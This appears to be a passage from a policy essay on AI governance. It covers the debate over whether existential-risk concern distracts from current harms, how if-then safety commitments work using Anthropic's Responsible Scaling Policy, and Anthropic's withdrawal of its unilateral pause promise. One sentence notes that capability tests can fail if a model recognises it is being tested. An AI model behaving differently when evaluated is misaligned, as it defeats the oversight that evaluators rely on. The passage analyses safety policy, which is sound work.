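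Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that reading about one danger makes people care less about another. But they measured opinions after a few headlines, not after years of news coverage, and the public does not set research budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

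An institution can shift its attention even if the public does not. The second *International AI Safety Report* left out bias and privacy to concentrate on the frontier. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, worry that companies' safety thresholds focus too much on advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities and too little on current hazards such as large-scale discrimination. By contrast, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the premises of the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms. It finds the argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate problems has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside the debate about existential risk. The debate could still have caused some distraction, because attention to present harms might have grown even faster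 without it.

Legislators do not always have to choose between addressing current AI and preparing for future systems. Gebru and her co-authors called for rules that make companies document their training data and models and take responsibility for what their products generate. Casper and colleagues want much of the same documentation in order to learn about future risks. One reporting law could serve both purposes if it covers discrimination and fraud as well as weapons.

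### How if-then commitments work

People who disagree about when a dangerous system will arrive may still agree on what to do if it does. An if-then commitment is a rule that takes effect when a model shows a specified capability, whenever that happens. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this idea in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and 16 companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

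The rule on chemical and biological weapons in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, shows the steps:

1. **Capability.** The company names an ability that would be dangerous. Here, a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.
2. **Test.** Evaluators check whether a model has the ability, with anything from quick questions about biology to long laboratory trials.
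3. **Safeguard.** If the model has the ability, or the company cannot rule it out, stronger protections apply. They include programs that block dangerous requests and answers, extra access only for trusted users, continual attempts to find ways around the controls, and security against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic activated this level of protection in May 2025. It had amended the policy's details three times by the end of May 2026, according to Anthropic's list of versions.

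No step is tied to a year, so the safeguards apply sooner if the capability appears much sooner than expected. If it never appears, the company has paid only for the tests. This also answers much of the argument for restraint, because the costly duties begin only when there is evidence about an actual model. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both support the rule.

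The rule still depends on naming the right capability. Raman and colleagues point out that capability thresholds leave out harms that build up as many people use a system, such as discrimination across a job market. A list limited to help for human attackers would also miss cases like the Hugging Face breach. Naming a capability also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) finds it unclear whether companies' capability thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level. Aviation regulators instead limit the risk directly, requiring that the failures that would prevent a safe landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

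Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable and then work out which capabilities would exceed it. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to use alone, so companies would still base most decisions on capabilities. They think regulators should ultimately set the tolerable level, and there is good reason for this, because risks that companies accept separately can add up. Suppose ten companies each release five models, and each company accepts a 0.01 percentage point increase per model in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. If the risks simply add up, the total increase is half a percentage point, which no single company decided to accept.

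An if-then rule also assumes that tests will detect the capability. Tests can fail if a model recognises that it is being tested, and even valid results may be inconclusive. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected and calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". Even a numerical threshold can leave people disagreeing about whether it has been crossed. In version 3.0, one threshold for automated research applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up at the company, which is close to that threshold, with an interval that spans it. The two figures use different baselines, so METR's estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

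The safest response to ambiguity is to apply the safeguard unless tests can rule the capability out, as Anthropic did in 2025. The safeguard is an unnecessary burden if the model turns out to be harmless. Raman and colleagues favour a similar margin of safety and argue for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds before any harm occurs.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The last step is useful only if the safeguard is ready in time. If it is not, a company can keep its commitment only by stopping. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its development outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

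Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, withdrew that unilateral promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it has promised to stay in line with them where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

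Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It added that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act, that the political climate was against regulation, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

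Anthropic's promise was valuable because it would hold when keeping it became difficult, but the company withdrew it as that point approached. Changing the policy openly before having to break it had some merit. Other companies' frameworks are also voluntary, so a government cannot safely assume they will hold under the same pressure.

Anthropic's reasoning supports legislation more than it supports leaving safety to companies. If a developer who stops will lose to one who does not, a law that binds both removes much of that problem, at least within one country. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. However, a law that only requires developers to publish a framework lets each of them decide what to do when a model becomes dangerous. To make an if-then rule binding, the statute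 or a regulator would have to set the capability that triggers it and the minimum safeguard, and someone other than the developer would have to judge the test.
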